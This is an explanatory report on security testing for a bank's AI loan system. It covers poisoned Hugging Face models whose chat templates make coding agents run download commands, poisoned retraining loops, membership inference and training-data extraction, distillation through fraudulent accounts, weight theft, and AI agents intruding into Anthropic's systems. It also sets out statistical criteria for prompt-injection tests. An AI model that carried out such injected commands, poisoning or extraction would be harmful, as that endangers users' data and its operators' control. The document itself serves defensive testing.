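In November 2026, the security firm malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. The firm found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). The attackers tampered with the chat template, a small script in the model file that formats every prompt. In two of the models, they also attached a program that gives an outsider remote control of a Windows computer. They placed it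 after the weights, in a part of the file that the software that runs models never reads. On 26 November, an update to the template made these two models begin every reply with a command to unpack and run the program. The other three models gave coding agents a command to download and run a script whenever the user typed "What is".

Not everyone who downloaded the two models was necessarily a victim. Copies from before 26 November contained the program but not the instruction to start it, and a command in a reply does nothing until a person or an agent runs it. A company that had recorded the file's hash before that date would have noticed the update, but not the program already inside. A search of the weights for a backdoor would have missed both, so the check has to cover the whole file.

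Another attacker put the malicious code in files that run while a model is loading. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that code in a fake language model stole passwords from anyone who loaded it with a setting that lets code from the repository run. The bank can leave that setting off and open new models on an isolated computer that stores no passwords.

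Software packages need the same care. In October 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to language models. *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (The Hacker News, 2026) traces the attack to a leaked key that nobody had revoked. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers used stolen access tokens both to submit the packages and to approve them. The packages went out through the project's usual channels, so checking that a download came from the official source would not have helped. The bank could reduce this risk by waiting some days before installing routine updates, although it should install urgent security fixes sooner.

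### A poisoned feedback loop

Suppose the bank retrains its classifier every three months on recent scans. If a loan officer has corrected a label, the engineers use the correction; otherwise they use the classifier's own label. A dishonest broker owns a small payroll company whose payslips have an unusual blue border.

1. The broker's first clients submit real payslips with the border. The classifier has never seen this layout and labels them "altered".
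2. The officers phone the employers, who confirm the salaries, and change the labels to "genuine". These corrections are right.
3. At the next retraining, the classifier begins to associate the blue border with genuine payslips.
4. It now passes many payslips with the border by itself, including some with forged salaries. Nobody checks these, so they enter the next training set as "genuine" and strengthen the association.

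The engineers test each new version on their usual 500 forged payslips, none of which has a blue border. The table also shows what they would find if they made 100 forgeries with one. (All figures are illustrative.)

| Version of the classifier | Blue-border payslips added to training data so far | Usual forgeries labelled "altered", out of 500 | Blue-border forgeries labelled "genuine", out of 100 |
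|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 480 | 4 |
| First retraining | 60 | 479 | 31 |
| Second retraining | 190 | 481 | 78 |
| Third retraining | 420 | 480 | 97 |

The usual test doesn't reveal this problem at any stage. To find it, the testers should list the layouts, employers and brokers that have become more common in the training data or attracted many corrections. They should then forge new payslips with those features and compare how the old and new classifiers handle them. In this example, they would see the rise from 4 to 31 before the first retrained version went into use.

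The bank can weaken the loop by training only on labels that a person has checked. That would keep out most of the forged salaries, but the first 60 payslips would still get in because their labels are correct. The engineers should also limit how many payslips with one layout they add at a time. For each new layout, they can make their own forgeries and add them to the training data with the label "altered", so the classifier can't treat the border as proof that a payslip is genuine.

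## Testing for leaks of data and theft of models

The attackers described so far put something into the loan system, such as an altered payslip or a poisoned record, whereas a confidentiality attack takes information out. The system may keep working normally, with no bad loan or strange letter to alert the bank, so testers have to look for the leak itself.

The table separates four such attacks. Anyone who succeeds at the last one can carry out the other three without a limit on queries.

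| Attack | What the attacker gets | Access needed | How to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Whether one person's record was in the training data | That record, the model's answer to it, and similar data | Try to tell training records from records the bank held back |
| Reconstruction | The contents of training records | Ordinary prompts | Ask for planted records and for matching ones the model never saw |
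| Copying through answers | A model that behaves like the original | Many queries, often from many accounts | Train a copy on the answers and measure how often it agrees |
| Weight theft | The model itself | A way into the computers that hold the file, or help from staff | Try to steal a dummy file |

### Was this person in the training data?

A membership inference attack on the bank's scoring model could reveal that a particular woman once borrowed from the bank, which a landlord or former husband might want to know.

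*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) introduced what is still the standard membership inference attack. It relies on the fact that a model is usually more confident about records it was trained on, and that the size of this difference varies from record to record.

1. The attackers collect loan records similar to the bank's and train many models of their own, called shadow models. Half of these learn from the woman's record and half do not.
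2. They give her record to every shadow model and note *p*, its confidence in the correct answer. They convert *p* to log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), because the converted values roughly follow a bell curve.
3. They fit one bell curve to the models that had her record and another to the models that did not.
4. They submit her record to the bank's model and calculate which curve makes its answer more likely.

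Suppose she is a florist with an unusual income who repaid her loan. Shadow models trained on her record give her about a 97% chance of repaying, and the others give her about 80% (all figures here are illustrative). If the bank's model gives 96%, it was probably trained on her record. For a clerk with an ordinary salary, both groups of shadow models give about 90%, so the attack fails. People with unusual finances are therefore the most exposed.

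The attackers need the model's confidence and her whole record, including whether she repaid. The bank tells applicants only its decision, which makes the attack harder for an outsider but not for an employee who has copied the scoring model. The bank's own testers have both the records and the model's confidence. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 shadow models for most of their tests. Small image models took about six minutes each, or roughly 26 hours of computing for all 256.

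### Why the false-positive rate has to be very low

The true-positive rate is the share of people in the training data whom the attack flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of people outside it whom the attack wrongly flags. Researchers used to report average accuracy instead, which doesn't show whether an attack can identify some people in the training data with very few false positives.

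Carlini and colleagues compare two imaginary attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. The other is right about any given person 50.05% of the time. They have the same average accuracy, but the first exposes some people completely and the second is useless. A real example is an older attack that flags a record as training data if the model's loss on it is low. Its accuracy was about 60% on a model trained on CIFAR-10, but only 48% on the 1% of images where it was most confident. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it identified none of the training images, while the attack with shadow models identified 8.4% of them.

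That 8.4% may overstate the danger to a well-trained model. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel et al., 2026) repeated the attack and found that the original type of CIFAR-10 model had a loss 71 times as high on new images as on its training images. Standard techniques against such overfitting brought the ratio below 2 and slightly improved accuracy. The attack's true-positive rate fell from 10.3% to 2.7%, and to 0.5% with a pre-trained model as the starting point. On shopping records, which are closer to the bank's data, the rate fell from 4.5% to 0.8%, but the model's accuracy also dropped by almost two percentage points. The bank can calculate this loss ratio for its scoring model in a few minutes, as an early warning before a full test.

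How much a flag reveals also depends on what the attacker already knew, and the bank can't assume that attackers know nothing. Suppose a city has a million adults and 10,000 of them are in the bank's training data. With a true-positive rate of 0.8% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attacker who tested everybody would flag about 80 borrowers and 990 other people, so 7% of the flags would be right. But a landlord who already thought a tenant was 50% likely to have borrowed from the bank would be 89% sure after a flag.

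### A limit from differential privacy

Differential privacy is a property of the training procedure, and it limits every membership attack, including those that nobody has invented yet. The developers add random noise during training, so the procedure can produce many different models from the same data. Let *M* be the procedure, *X* a dataset with the florist's record and *X′* the same dataset without it. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private, in the definition that *Power Mechanism* (2025) gives, if for every such pair of datasets, either way round, and every set *Z* of possible results

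Pr[*M*(*X*) in *Z*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*X′*) in *Z*] + δ

Now let *Z* contain all the models that would lead a particular attacker to conclude that she was in the data. The probability on the left is then the attacker's true-positive rate, and the probability on the right is the false-positive rate. So

true-positive rate ≤ *e*^ε × false-positive rate + δ

With ε = 1, a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a negligible δ, the true-positive rate is at most 2.718 × 0.1%, or about 0.27%. An attacker who wrongly flagged one outsider in 1,000 could therefore expect to identify at most 27 of the 10,000 borrowers in the training data. *Beyond the Worst Case* (2025) describes the guarantee as one against an attacker who chooses both datasets, so the limit holds even if the attacker knows everyone else's record. But δ has to be small, because a δ of 0.1% would raise the limit to 0.37%.

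The usual way to get this property is to cap each record's influence on every training step (clipping) and then add noise in proportion to the cap. The noise reduces accuracy. The accuracy figures in the table come from *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025), which reports results for privately trained models on a public set of bank marketing data, with a low, a medium and a high cap. The second column is calculated from the formula.

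| ε | Highest possible true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives | Accuracy with low, medium and high cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 83%, 80%, 74% |
| 2.5 | 1.2% | 83%, 83%, 81% |
| 5 | 14.8% | 83%, 82%, 82% |
| 15 | No limit | 83%, 82%, 82% |

With the low cap, strong privacy barely reduced accuracy on this dataset, while a badly chosen cap reduced it by eight percentage points. The effect on accuracy also depends on the data. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the best accuracy was 57% at ε = 1 and 73% at ε = 15. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) uses a different privacy scale and reports prediction loss, which is lower for better models. Going from the weakest to the strongest privacy setting raised the loss from about 0.54 to 0.62 on Credit-g, a set of 1,000 German loans, but only from about 0.45 to 0.46 on a much larger set of credit card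 accounts. The loss probably rose more on the smaller set because the noise needed to hide one person has a larger effect when there are fewer other people in the data.

Some developers choose an ε so large that the formula guarantees little. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, any ε above 6.9 allows a true-positive rate of 100%. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) includes values of 10 and 20 in its tests, partly on the grounds that the noise can still make attacks less successful in practice. If the bank used such a value, it would be relying on its own attack tests, as it would with ordinary techniques against overfitting.

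Software vendors may also promise too much. NIST gives the example of a vendor who guarantees that nobody can ever re-identify a person in a database. Its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) are meant to help buyers assess such claims. The bank should ask for ε and δ, and what counts as one record. If the guarantee covers single loans and a customer has had three, the formula applies three times, and her limit at ε = 1 rises from 0.27% to about 2%.

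### Reconstructing training data

A language model can reproduce parts of its training text, and extracting them may require no special access. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes sending 5,000 blank email headers to GPT-J-6B, an older open model. On average, the replies contained 374 different email addresses that appeared in the model's training data, which included emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron.

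Testers have to check whether the model memorized the text or guessed it. For *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) chose 200 Enron employees whose email addresses did not follow an obvious pattern such as first name, dot, last name. They added 100 invented employees as decoys. When they prompted DeepSeek-V3.1 with each name in several wordings, it produced 15.5% of the real addresses.

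They then trained the model further on about 1,000 harmless factual questions that contained no personal contact details, and asked again. It now produced 37.0% of the real addresses and still none of the decoys. Two other models also leaked more after the same treatment. DeepSeek's refusal rate did not change, and the smallest model showed no lasting decline on a short test of general knowledge, so a supplier that checked only those results before release would have missed the leak. The study covers one type of data from one company, but it gives the bank a reason to repeat its extraction tests after every update, even one unrelated to customers.

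Longer texts can leak too. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover 13 books from four commercial models in 2025. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet for about $120 in fees, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro for $2.44, and only 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Most of their other attempts recovered a tenth of a book or less. These books are also famous and, unlike a loan file, probably occur many times in training data. As a check, the team tried a novel published after the models were trained, and failed with all four.

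That kind of check is essential when the text is short. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, gave an open model the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and counted how often it reproduced the next ten tokens exactly. It did so for 7.5% of passages from its training data and 1.8% of comparable passages written too late to be included. About 24% of the apparent leaks were therefore just predictable text.

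Suppose the bank trains a language model on its old decision letters so that new drafts match their style. Testers write 400 letters to invented customers and add 200 of them to the training data. After training, they ask the model for each customer's salary. In this illustration, it gives the right figure for 46 of the customers whose letters were in the training data and 14 of those whose letters were not. The model can guess some salaries correctly because many are round numbers, so memorization accounts for only about 32 of the 46. The bank could avoid most of this risk by replacing real names and salaries with invented ones before training.

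### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker who wants the model rather than its data can ask it many questions and train another model on the answers. Developers call this distillation and often use it to make smaller versions of their own models.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

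The campaigns averaged roughly 700 exchanges per account, which need not look unusual for a business customer. One network that resold access ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated requests. Anthropic detected the campaigns by looking across accounts for signs such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of variations on the same prompt. A limit on queries per account is therefore useful for restraining a runaway agent but does little against a copier with thousands of accounts.

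Anthropic responded with classifiers for copying patterns, tools that detect coordinated accounts, and stricter checks on the educational, research and start-up accounts that fraudsters most often used. It also shared technical indicators with other developers, cloud companies and authorities, and was working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training. It did not report how well any of these measures worked. The account comes only from Anthropic, which competes with the three companies and uses the case to argue for export controls on chips. It published too little of its evidence for an outsider to check who was responsible.

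A broker with a good copy of the bank's scoring model could try out applications on it until one passed. To test for this, the bank's testers can copy the model themselves. They submit invented applications, train a substitute on the decisions and count how often it agrees with the original on new applications. If the substitute agrees on 70% of them after 1,000 invented applications and on 94% after 10,000 (again illustrative), the bank knows roughly how many applications it has to prevent or notice. At 300 applications a day, 10,000 would be more than a month's business. The testers should spread the invented applications over many names and addresses and see whether the bank's fraud staff notice.

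### Stealing the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the original without restrictions or monitoring, whereas copying a model by using its answers produces only an imitation. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), draws on interviews with 32 experts and defines five security levels according to the kind of attacker a system should be able to stop.

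| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | The most capable state institutions in their routine operations |
| 5 | The same institutions when the theft is a top priority |

RAND lists 38 ways to reach the weights, from guessed passwords and bribes to armed break-ins, and has experts rate how feasible each is for each kind of attacker. It assigns each protective measure to the lowest level at which the attacker could realistically use the method it blocks. Eight of the 38 methods are probably out of reach for attackers at the first three levels but feasible for states. The experts agreed fairly closely about less capable attackers and about the danger from insiders. They disagreed much more about states, whose best methods rarely become public, so the evidence for the upper levels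 is weaker.

The scheme suits the largest models best, because their weights fill terabytes and a company can notice or block such a large transfer. The bank's scoring model might fit in an email attachment, but the bank can still use the levels to decide which attacker to defend against. Its threat model includes an employee or contractor who copies the scoring model, so the file needs level 3 protection. To test that protection, testers put a dummy file of the same size beside the real one and try to take it, first from the internet and then from an ordinary employee's account. They record how far they get and whether anyone notices. No such test can establish level 5 protection, because the testers don't have a state's resources.

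Leading AI developers don't publicly state which level they have reached, according to the speaker in *Security*, an undated talk from the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker estimated that most had nearly completed level 2 and were moving towards level 3, with perhaps a few working on parts of level 4. If that is right, a determined state could probably steal their weights. Specialists are still defining the highest level in detail, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first version.

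Thieves may steal the know-how behind a model instead of the model itself. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies a similar five-level scheme to training methods and designs, and describes 44 ways to steal them. Methods and designs are harder to guard than weights, since an employee can pass one on in a short conversation.

### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral reported that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. According to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), which follows a report in The Washington Post, the agents got in through flaws in other companies' software that Anthropic used for administration and sales. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages.

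Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited amount of information in its IT, sales and personnel systems, but said that model weights, source code and users' conversations with Claude were not affected. It said its monitoring had detected part of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it blocked the access the same day, and that it had no evidence of anyone else using the flaws. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the findings' implications for national security.

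Even by Anthropic's account, outsiders found a way in that its own staff had not closed. Testing a model's answers would not have found it, because the flaws were in ordinary business software. The intrusion is weak evidence of how secure the weights were, since neither account describes a sustained attempt to reach them. But internal messages can contain passwords, and a list of salaries helps anyone looking for an employee to bribe.

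Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, called connecting outside applications to company systems a huge problem for everyone. The bank has the same problem with its personnel, messaging and customer-relations software. It should let its outside testers attack those connections as well as the loan system. It should also agree with the testers in writing beforehand on which systems they may enter, when they must stop and what they may publish.

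## Turning test results into a decision to pass or fail

The bank's tests produced counts. For example, the loan system labelled 360 of 480 forged payslips "genuine" and returned no stranger's record for any of 20 application files. Whoever decides whether the system may go into use needs to know how much each count proves, and needs a criterion that the bank wrote down before the test.

### What a clean test proves

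Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to extract another customer's record, and all of them fail. The true success rate may still be above zero, because the testers may have been unlucky. If the rate is *p*, a single attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

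(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If none of 300 attempts succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. The bound means that if the true rate were 1% or more, a test of this size would find no successful attacks at most about one time in 20. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 1%.

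An attacker needs only one success. The chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 minus the chance that they all fail:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once. A system this vulnerable could still block all 300 attempts in a test. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with 100 attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, testers would need about 5,840 attempts without a success.

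Successful attacks are easier to interpret, because one confirmed leak proves that the attack works. If 3 of the 300 attempts succeed, the measured rate is 1% and the upper bound on the true rate is about 2.6%.

### Dependent attempts and changing attacks

Both formulas assume that attempts are independent, meaning the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. Tests often break this assumption. If the 300 attempts consist of 30 injections run ten times each, and each injection gives nearly the same result every time, the testers have only about 30 separate observations, and the upper bound is 9.5%.

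An attacker's attempts aren't independent. Suppose 1% of forged payslips always pass the classifier and the rest never do. A forger who uploads the same payslip 100 times still has only a 1% chance of success. A forger who sees the classifier's scores can improve the payslip after each failure, so the hundredth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first.

Testers can deal with this by counting files instead of attempts. They give the attacker 50 attempts on each of 300 application files, with feedback, and count the files where at least one attempt succeeds. Attempts on the same file can then depend on one another without invalidating the calculation, provided the files differ enough. If no attempt obtains a record, testers can be 95% confident that an attacker with 50 attempts per file would succeed on at most about 1% of such files. The bank's earlier test also had no successes,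 but it used only 20 files, so its upper bound is 14%.

A larger sample can't correct for a weak attack method. In the classifier test, random noise got 4 of 480 forgeries labelled "genuine", which gives an upper bound of 1.9% on its success rate. All the testers' attacks together got 360 of the 480 through, or 75%. The 1.9% bound is correct for random noise, but a forger can use a stronger attack. An adaptive attacker looks for the method that the testers left out, so a report should always name the attack that produced the bound.

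Language models add another source of variation because they can give different outputs for the same input. In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) propose defining reproducibility as stable measurements instead of identical outputs. Testers would set a baseline by fixing the software versions and the random seeds (the starting values for the model's random choices). They would then vary the conditions as they vary in real use, and report confidence intervals and the variation between runs.

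A team can also get a clean result by repeating the test. If each attack has a 1% chance of succeeding, there is about a 5% chance that all 300 attempts in a test will fail, but about a 40% chance that this will happen at least once in ten tests. The bank should therefore record every run. After a repair, the testers also need new forgeries, because a classifier retrained on the old ones will probably pass the old test.

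### A criterion that the system can fail

"The assistant is resistant to prompt injection" is a poor acceptance criterion because no test result clearly contradicts it. A supplier could say it after blocking ten well-known injections. The table gives a criterion for one kind of harm, the disclosure of customer records. (All details are illustrative.)

| Part | The bank's criterion |
|---|---|
| Attacker | An applicant with the skills of a professional security tester |
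| Access | Uploads files, knows the defences and sees the assistant's tool calls |
| Attempt budget | 50 attempts on each of 300 files |
| Harm counted | The database returns anyone else's record, even if it never reaches a letter |
| Threshold | No such file among the 300 |
| Safeguards in place | Limited query tool and upload filter, set as in production |
| Residual risk | Success on up to about 1% of files, and attacks unlike those tested |
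| Accepted by | The head of lending, in writing, for six months |

The statistical bound probably overstates this risk. Ordinary code sets the application number for each query, and an engineer can read that code to check that the model cannot change the number. Bisconti and Galisai recommend an assurance case, a structured argument that connects each claim to its evidence and states the remaining risk. The bank's assurance case would combine the code review with the results from the 300 files. No such code controls the assistant's loan recommendations, so the bank would have to rely on the test alone. Even with the limited query tool, the assistant recommended forbidden loans for 12 of 20 files, which no sensible threshold would allow.

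For forged payslips, the bank can derive a threshold from the attacker's costs. If a forgery costs €10 and the loan is €20,000, the attack is profitable when more than 0.05% of attempts succeed. To show that the rate is lower, the bank would need about 6,000 independent attempts without a success. The classifier falls far short of this standard. The bank should therefore apply the threshold to the whole system, including the salary check with the employer, and count approved loans instead of the classifier's labels.

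The last row of the table matters because engineers have an interest in passing their own system. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), the technical specification TS 104 008, requires each system to have a named owner with the authority to spend money and accept risks. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the European Commission's department for digital policy, describes a comparable rule for general-purpose models. The code has providers allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It doesn't cover the loan system, but the bank could divide responsibility the same way. The head of lending would own the risk, and someone outside the lending department would check the evidence. The bank should also record the harm to applicants,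 who bear much of the risk without being asked to accept it.

### What the European standards require

CEN/CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), the draft prEN 18282, covers verification and testing in clause 11. The free sample gives only the clause's headings, which list five kinds of test. The examples in the table are one way to apply these tests to the loan system.

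| Kind of test in clause 11 | Example for the loan system |
|---|---|
| Poisoning resistance | Add mislabelled payslips to a copy of the training data, retrain and measure the effect |
| Adversarial | Alter forged payslips until the classifier labels them "genuine" |
| Confidentiality | Ask a model trained on old letters for the salaries in them |
| Model or algorithm exploitation | Upload files that make the assistant use unusual amounts of computation |
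| Composite and red-team | Try to obtain a loan by any combination of methods |

The composite test is necessary because results for separate components are hard to combine. Suppose 5% of forgeries get past the classifier and 10% of hidden instructions mislead the assistant. A skilled attacker can build one file that reliably does both, so multiplying the two rates to get 0.5% would understate the risk.

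Clause 11 also has headings for life cycle triggers and acceptance criteria. According to its scope, the draft will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate. Its introduction sets a more cautious goal of an appropriate level of resilience, in line with the state of the art. A provider would still have to justify what counts as appropriate.

The adopted standard, EN 304 223, sets no threshold for passing. The table shows which of its testing provisions are requirements and which are recommendations.

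| Provision in EN 304 223 | Strength |
|---|---|
| Developers test everything they release as part of a security assessment | Shall |
| Operators test before deployment, with the developers' support | Shall |
| Developers and operators re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use | Shall |
| If human oversight is a safeguard, they verify the technical measures that support it | Shall |
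| Developers and operators use independent security testers with relevant skills | Should |
| Developers share their findings with operators | Should |
| Developers check whether outputs reveal private parts of the model or its training data | Should |
| Developers run a new security test after a major update | Should |

The provision on human oversight is useful for the bank, which relies heavily on its loan officers. Testers can slip drafts with planted errors into the day's 300 applications and count how many the officers correct, in a normal week and in a holiday week. But the bank could meet the other requirements by having its own engineers run one weak attack and record the result. ETSI also requires developers and operators to design systems that withstand attacks, but it doesn't say how many attacks or how strong those attacks should be.

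ETSI has planned a companion document, TS 104 216, on assessing whether a system conforms to EN 304 223. The companion was still in development when ETSI announced the standard in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. In July 2026 it did not appear on *TC SAI*, the web page of ETSI's AI security committee, but that page shows only a selection of documents. Its publication is unconfirmed, so the bank should check ETSI's catalogue before writing its own method.

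### Independent testers

Developers tend to test a defence against the attacks they had in mind when they built it. Developers had run adaptive attacks on nearly all of the 13 image defences that Tramèr and colleagues later weakened, so lack of effort doesn't fully explain the failures. Developers also have a reason to stop testing once the results look good.

Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards could require adversarial testing by teams organisationally independent of development, and a process for fixing the problems they find. Such a team could be another department of the bank. If the bank hires outsiders, the product team should not choose them or decide whether to hire them again.

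Independent testers also need good access. Outsiders who have two weeks and can use only the upload page may find fewer weaknesses than the bank's own engineers would. The bank should give them the classifier's weights, the system prompt and a description of every defence.

Using two independent teams also helps assessors estimate how many weaknesses both have missed. Suppose one team finds 12 weaknesses and the other finds 10, with 4 in common. The second team found 4 of the first team's 12, or a third. If its 10 findings are also a third of all the weaknesses, there are about 30 in total. The teams have found 18 of them between them, so about 12 remain. The true total is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones.

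### When to test again

A test result applies to one version of the system and to the attacks known at the time. The bank should decide in advance which changes require which tests, as in this illustrative plan.

| Change | What the bank repeats |
|---|---|
| Quarterly retraining | Poisoning tests, and attacks on the classifier with new forgeries |
| Supplier replaces the language model | All injection, jailbreak and extraction tests |
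| Assistant gains an email tool | Threat model, then injection tests that count emails sent outside the bank |
| Researchers publish an attack on a defence the bank uses | Every test that depends on that defence, using the new attack |
| Six months without any of these | Composite test by an outside team |

EN 304 223 is stricter about threat modelling than about testing. It requires a new look at the threats when a system is used in a new setting, but only recommends a new security test, and only after a major update. Engineers under time pressure can call an update minor, and the retraining that added 60 payslips with blue borders would have looked minor. Bisconti and Galisai therefore want providers to document a decision rule before any change occurs. They accept that a full evaluation every time may cost too much, and want standards to separate what providers can monitor continuously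 from what needs periodic tests or a formal reassessment.

The bank can't apply its rule if the supplier changes the language model without notice. ETSI recommends that developers help operators prepare for model changes, for example with preview access and interfaces that let an operator choose a version. The bank should require both in its contract with the supplier.

New attacks are easy to overlook because nothing in the system changes when researchers publish one. The bank's monitoring can't detect the publication, so someone has to follow the research and have the authority to order a test.

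### Continuous auditing

An auditor who visits once a year may approve a system that the engineers change the following week. ETSI (2026) said it published TS 104 008 in January because audits at a single point in time are no longer sufficient for systems that keep changing. The AI Act doesn't prescribe continuous assessment, though ETSI expects future harmonised standards to require some form of it.

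1. The bank collects the requirements from laws, standards and its own policies in one document. If they conflict, binding law comes first, then harmonised standards.
2. It translates them into risks, measurable requirements and metrics. Each metric has a threshold, a method of measurement and a frequency. For example, software might check every week what share of draft letters contain another customer's data.
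3. The people with a stake in the system review and approve this plan, which is also a file that software can read.
4. Software collects the evidence, such as logs, samples of outputs and model weights. It does so at the set times, whenever the bank deploys a new model, and after warning signs such as a security anomaly.
5. It compares the measurements with the thresholds and reports the system as compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant.
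6. The bank corrects any failure, and the next round of measurements shows whether the correction worked.

This could catch an engineer's accidental change to the query tool within days instead of at the next annual audit. The bank can also include its supplier by having the software query the supplier's conformity status, but the bank then depends on metrics the supplier chose.

The main weakness is in step 2, which the organisation under audit leads, even when an outside auditor later reviews or accepts the result. ETSI requires the organisation to justify each threshold by the system's intended use and context, and to identify known sources of uncertainty. But if the organisation accepts a risk instead of reducing it, the assessment no longer covers that risk. A bank, for example, could accept its most difficult risks and report full compliance on the rest.

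One of ETSI's examples shows how a poor metric can mislead. An imaginary company has an assistant that summarises customer support tickets, and software scans its outputs and logs for personal data. The engineering team sets the limit at 0.5% of entries. The software finds personal data in 0.3%, so the system passes. At that rate, nearly one of the bank's 300 draft letters a day would contain personal data that should not be there.

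ETSI says a limit of zero is often impractical because detection tools raise false alarms. However, a person could check the flagged entries to rule out false alarms, without the limit having to allow real leaks. The tool can also miss leaks. If it finds only half of them, the true rate is 0.6% and the system should have failed. One of the company's two scanning methods is itself an AI model, so ETSI's rules require an account of its uncertainty, but the sample report gives only the 0.3% figure.

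In another example, a company uses a model to forecast sales. The software measures how far recent data have moved from the training data, using the population stability index. To calculate the index, it multiplies the change in each group's share of the data by the logarithm of the new share divided by the old, then adds up the results. A common rule treats anything below 0.1 as stable, and the company sets its limit at 0.20. When the index reaches 0.27, the system fails and the company plans to retrain the model on recent data.

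This metric would work badly against the broker who submits loan applications from invented florists. If florists rose from 1% to 5% of applications, the index for florists against everyone else would be only 0.066, which counts as stable. If the broker sent enough applications to exceed the limit, the planned response of retraining on recent data would put the poisoned records into the scoring model, as the broker intended. For any security metric, someone needs to ask how an attacker would stay below its limit and what the attacker would gain from the planned response.

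### Fixed thresholds and moving attacks

Bisconti and Galisai argue that a general standard can't set performance thresholds for every sector. A miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation could be unacceptable in a tool that helps doctors diagnose patients. They want general standards to specify the methods and evidence, and separate profiles to set the thresholds for each sector.

Thresholds go out of date. One based on this year's attacks may be too easy to meet next year, and developers can train a model to pass a test if they know its contents. A single threshold for all systems would probably be too lax for some and impossible for others to meet.

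But without a threshold, a weak system can pass by following the right process. Suppose the bank writes a threat model, hires independent testers, gives them five attempts per file and accepts a success rate of 20%. It documents its reasons and repeats the test every quarter. An assessor who checked only whether each step took place would find nothing wrong, although an applicant with 50 attempts could obtain other customers' records.

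This is the stronger objection for harms that ordinary code can prevent. The rule that the database never returns another customer's record doesn't become outdated when attackers find new wording. A sector profile for lending could permanently set the threshold for such leaks at zero. It could also require a minimum number of attack attempts and a minimum level of access for testers, so that a bank couldn't pass by testing too lightly.

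A threshold for how often the model follows hidden instructions can become outdated overnight, because new attacks can change the rate. The bank should still set one, give it an expiry date and require the testers to use the strongest attacks known on the day of the test.

If nobody knows what rate is tolerable, Bisconti and Galisai suggest a staged release with close monitoring. The bank could start with ten applications a day and have two officers check each one. This should reveal ordinary errors fairly quickly, but it gives weaker evidence about attacks, since a forger may wait until the bank handles all 300 applications and the second officer has gone.

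## Responding to an attack: detection, containment and recovery

An attack may still succeed even if the bank's assistant passes its test, so the bank needs a plan for responding. ETSI requires developers and operators to create, test and maintain an incident management plan and a recovery plan for each AI system. Operators must also adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI. But ETSI only recommends being able to restore a known good state, so a bank could meet the requirements by testing and maintaining its plans without keeping a clean copy of its classifier.

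### The response cycle

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (NIST SP 800-61, third revision; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) defines an incident as an occurrence that, without lawful authority, "actually or imminently jeopardizes" information or a system, or that breaks or threatens to break security rules. The definition does not require a human attacker, so it also covers an AI agent that breaks into a system on its own.

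The 2012 version of the guide described incident response as a cycle of phases handled by a separate team, when most incidents were over within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months. The new version therefore spreads the work over six functions, three for preparation (Govern, Identify and Protect) and three for the incident (Detect, Respond and Recover). Staff should often share lessons as soon as they learn them, without waiting for recovery to end.

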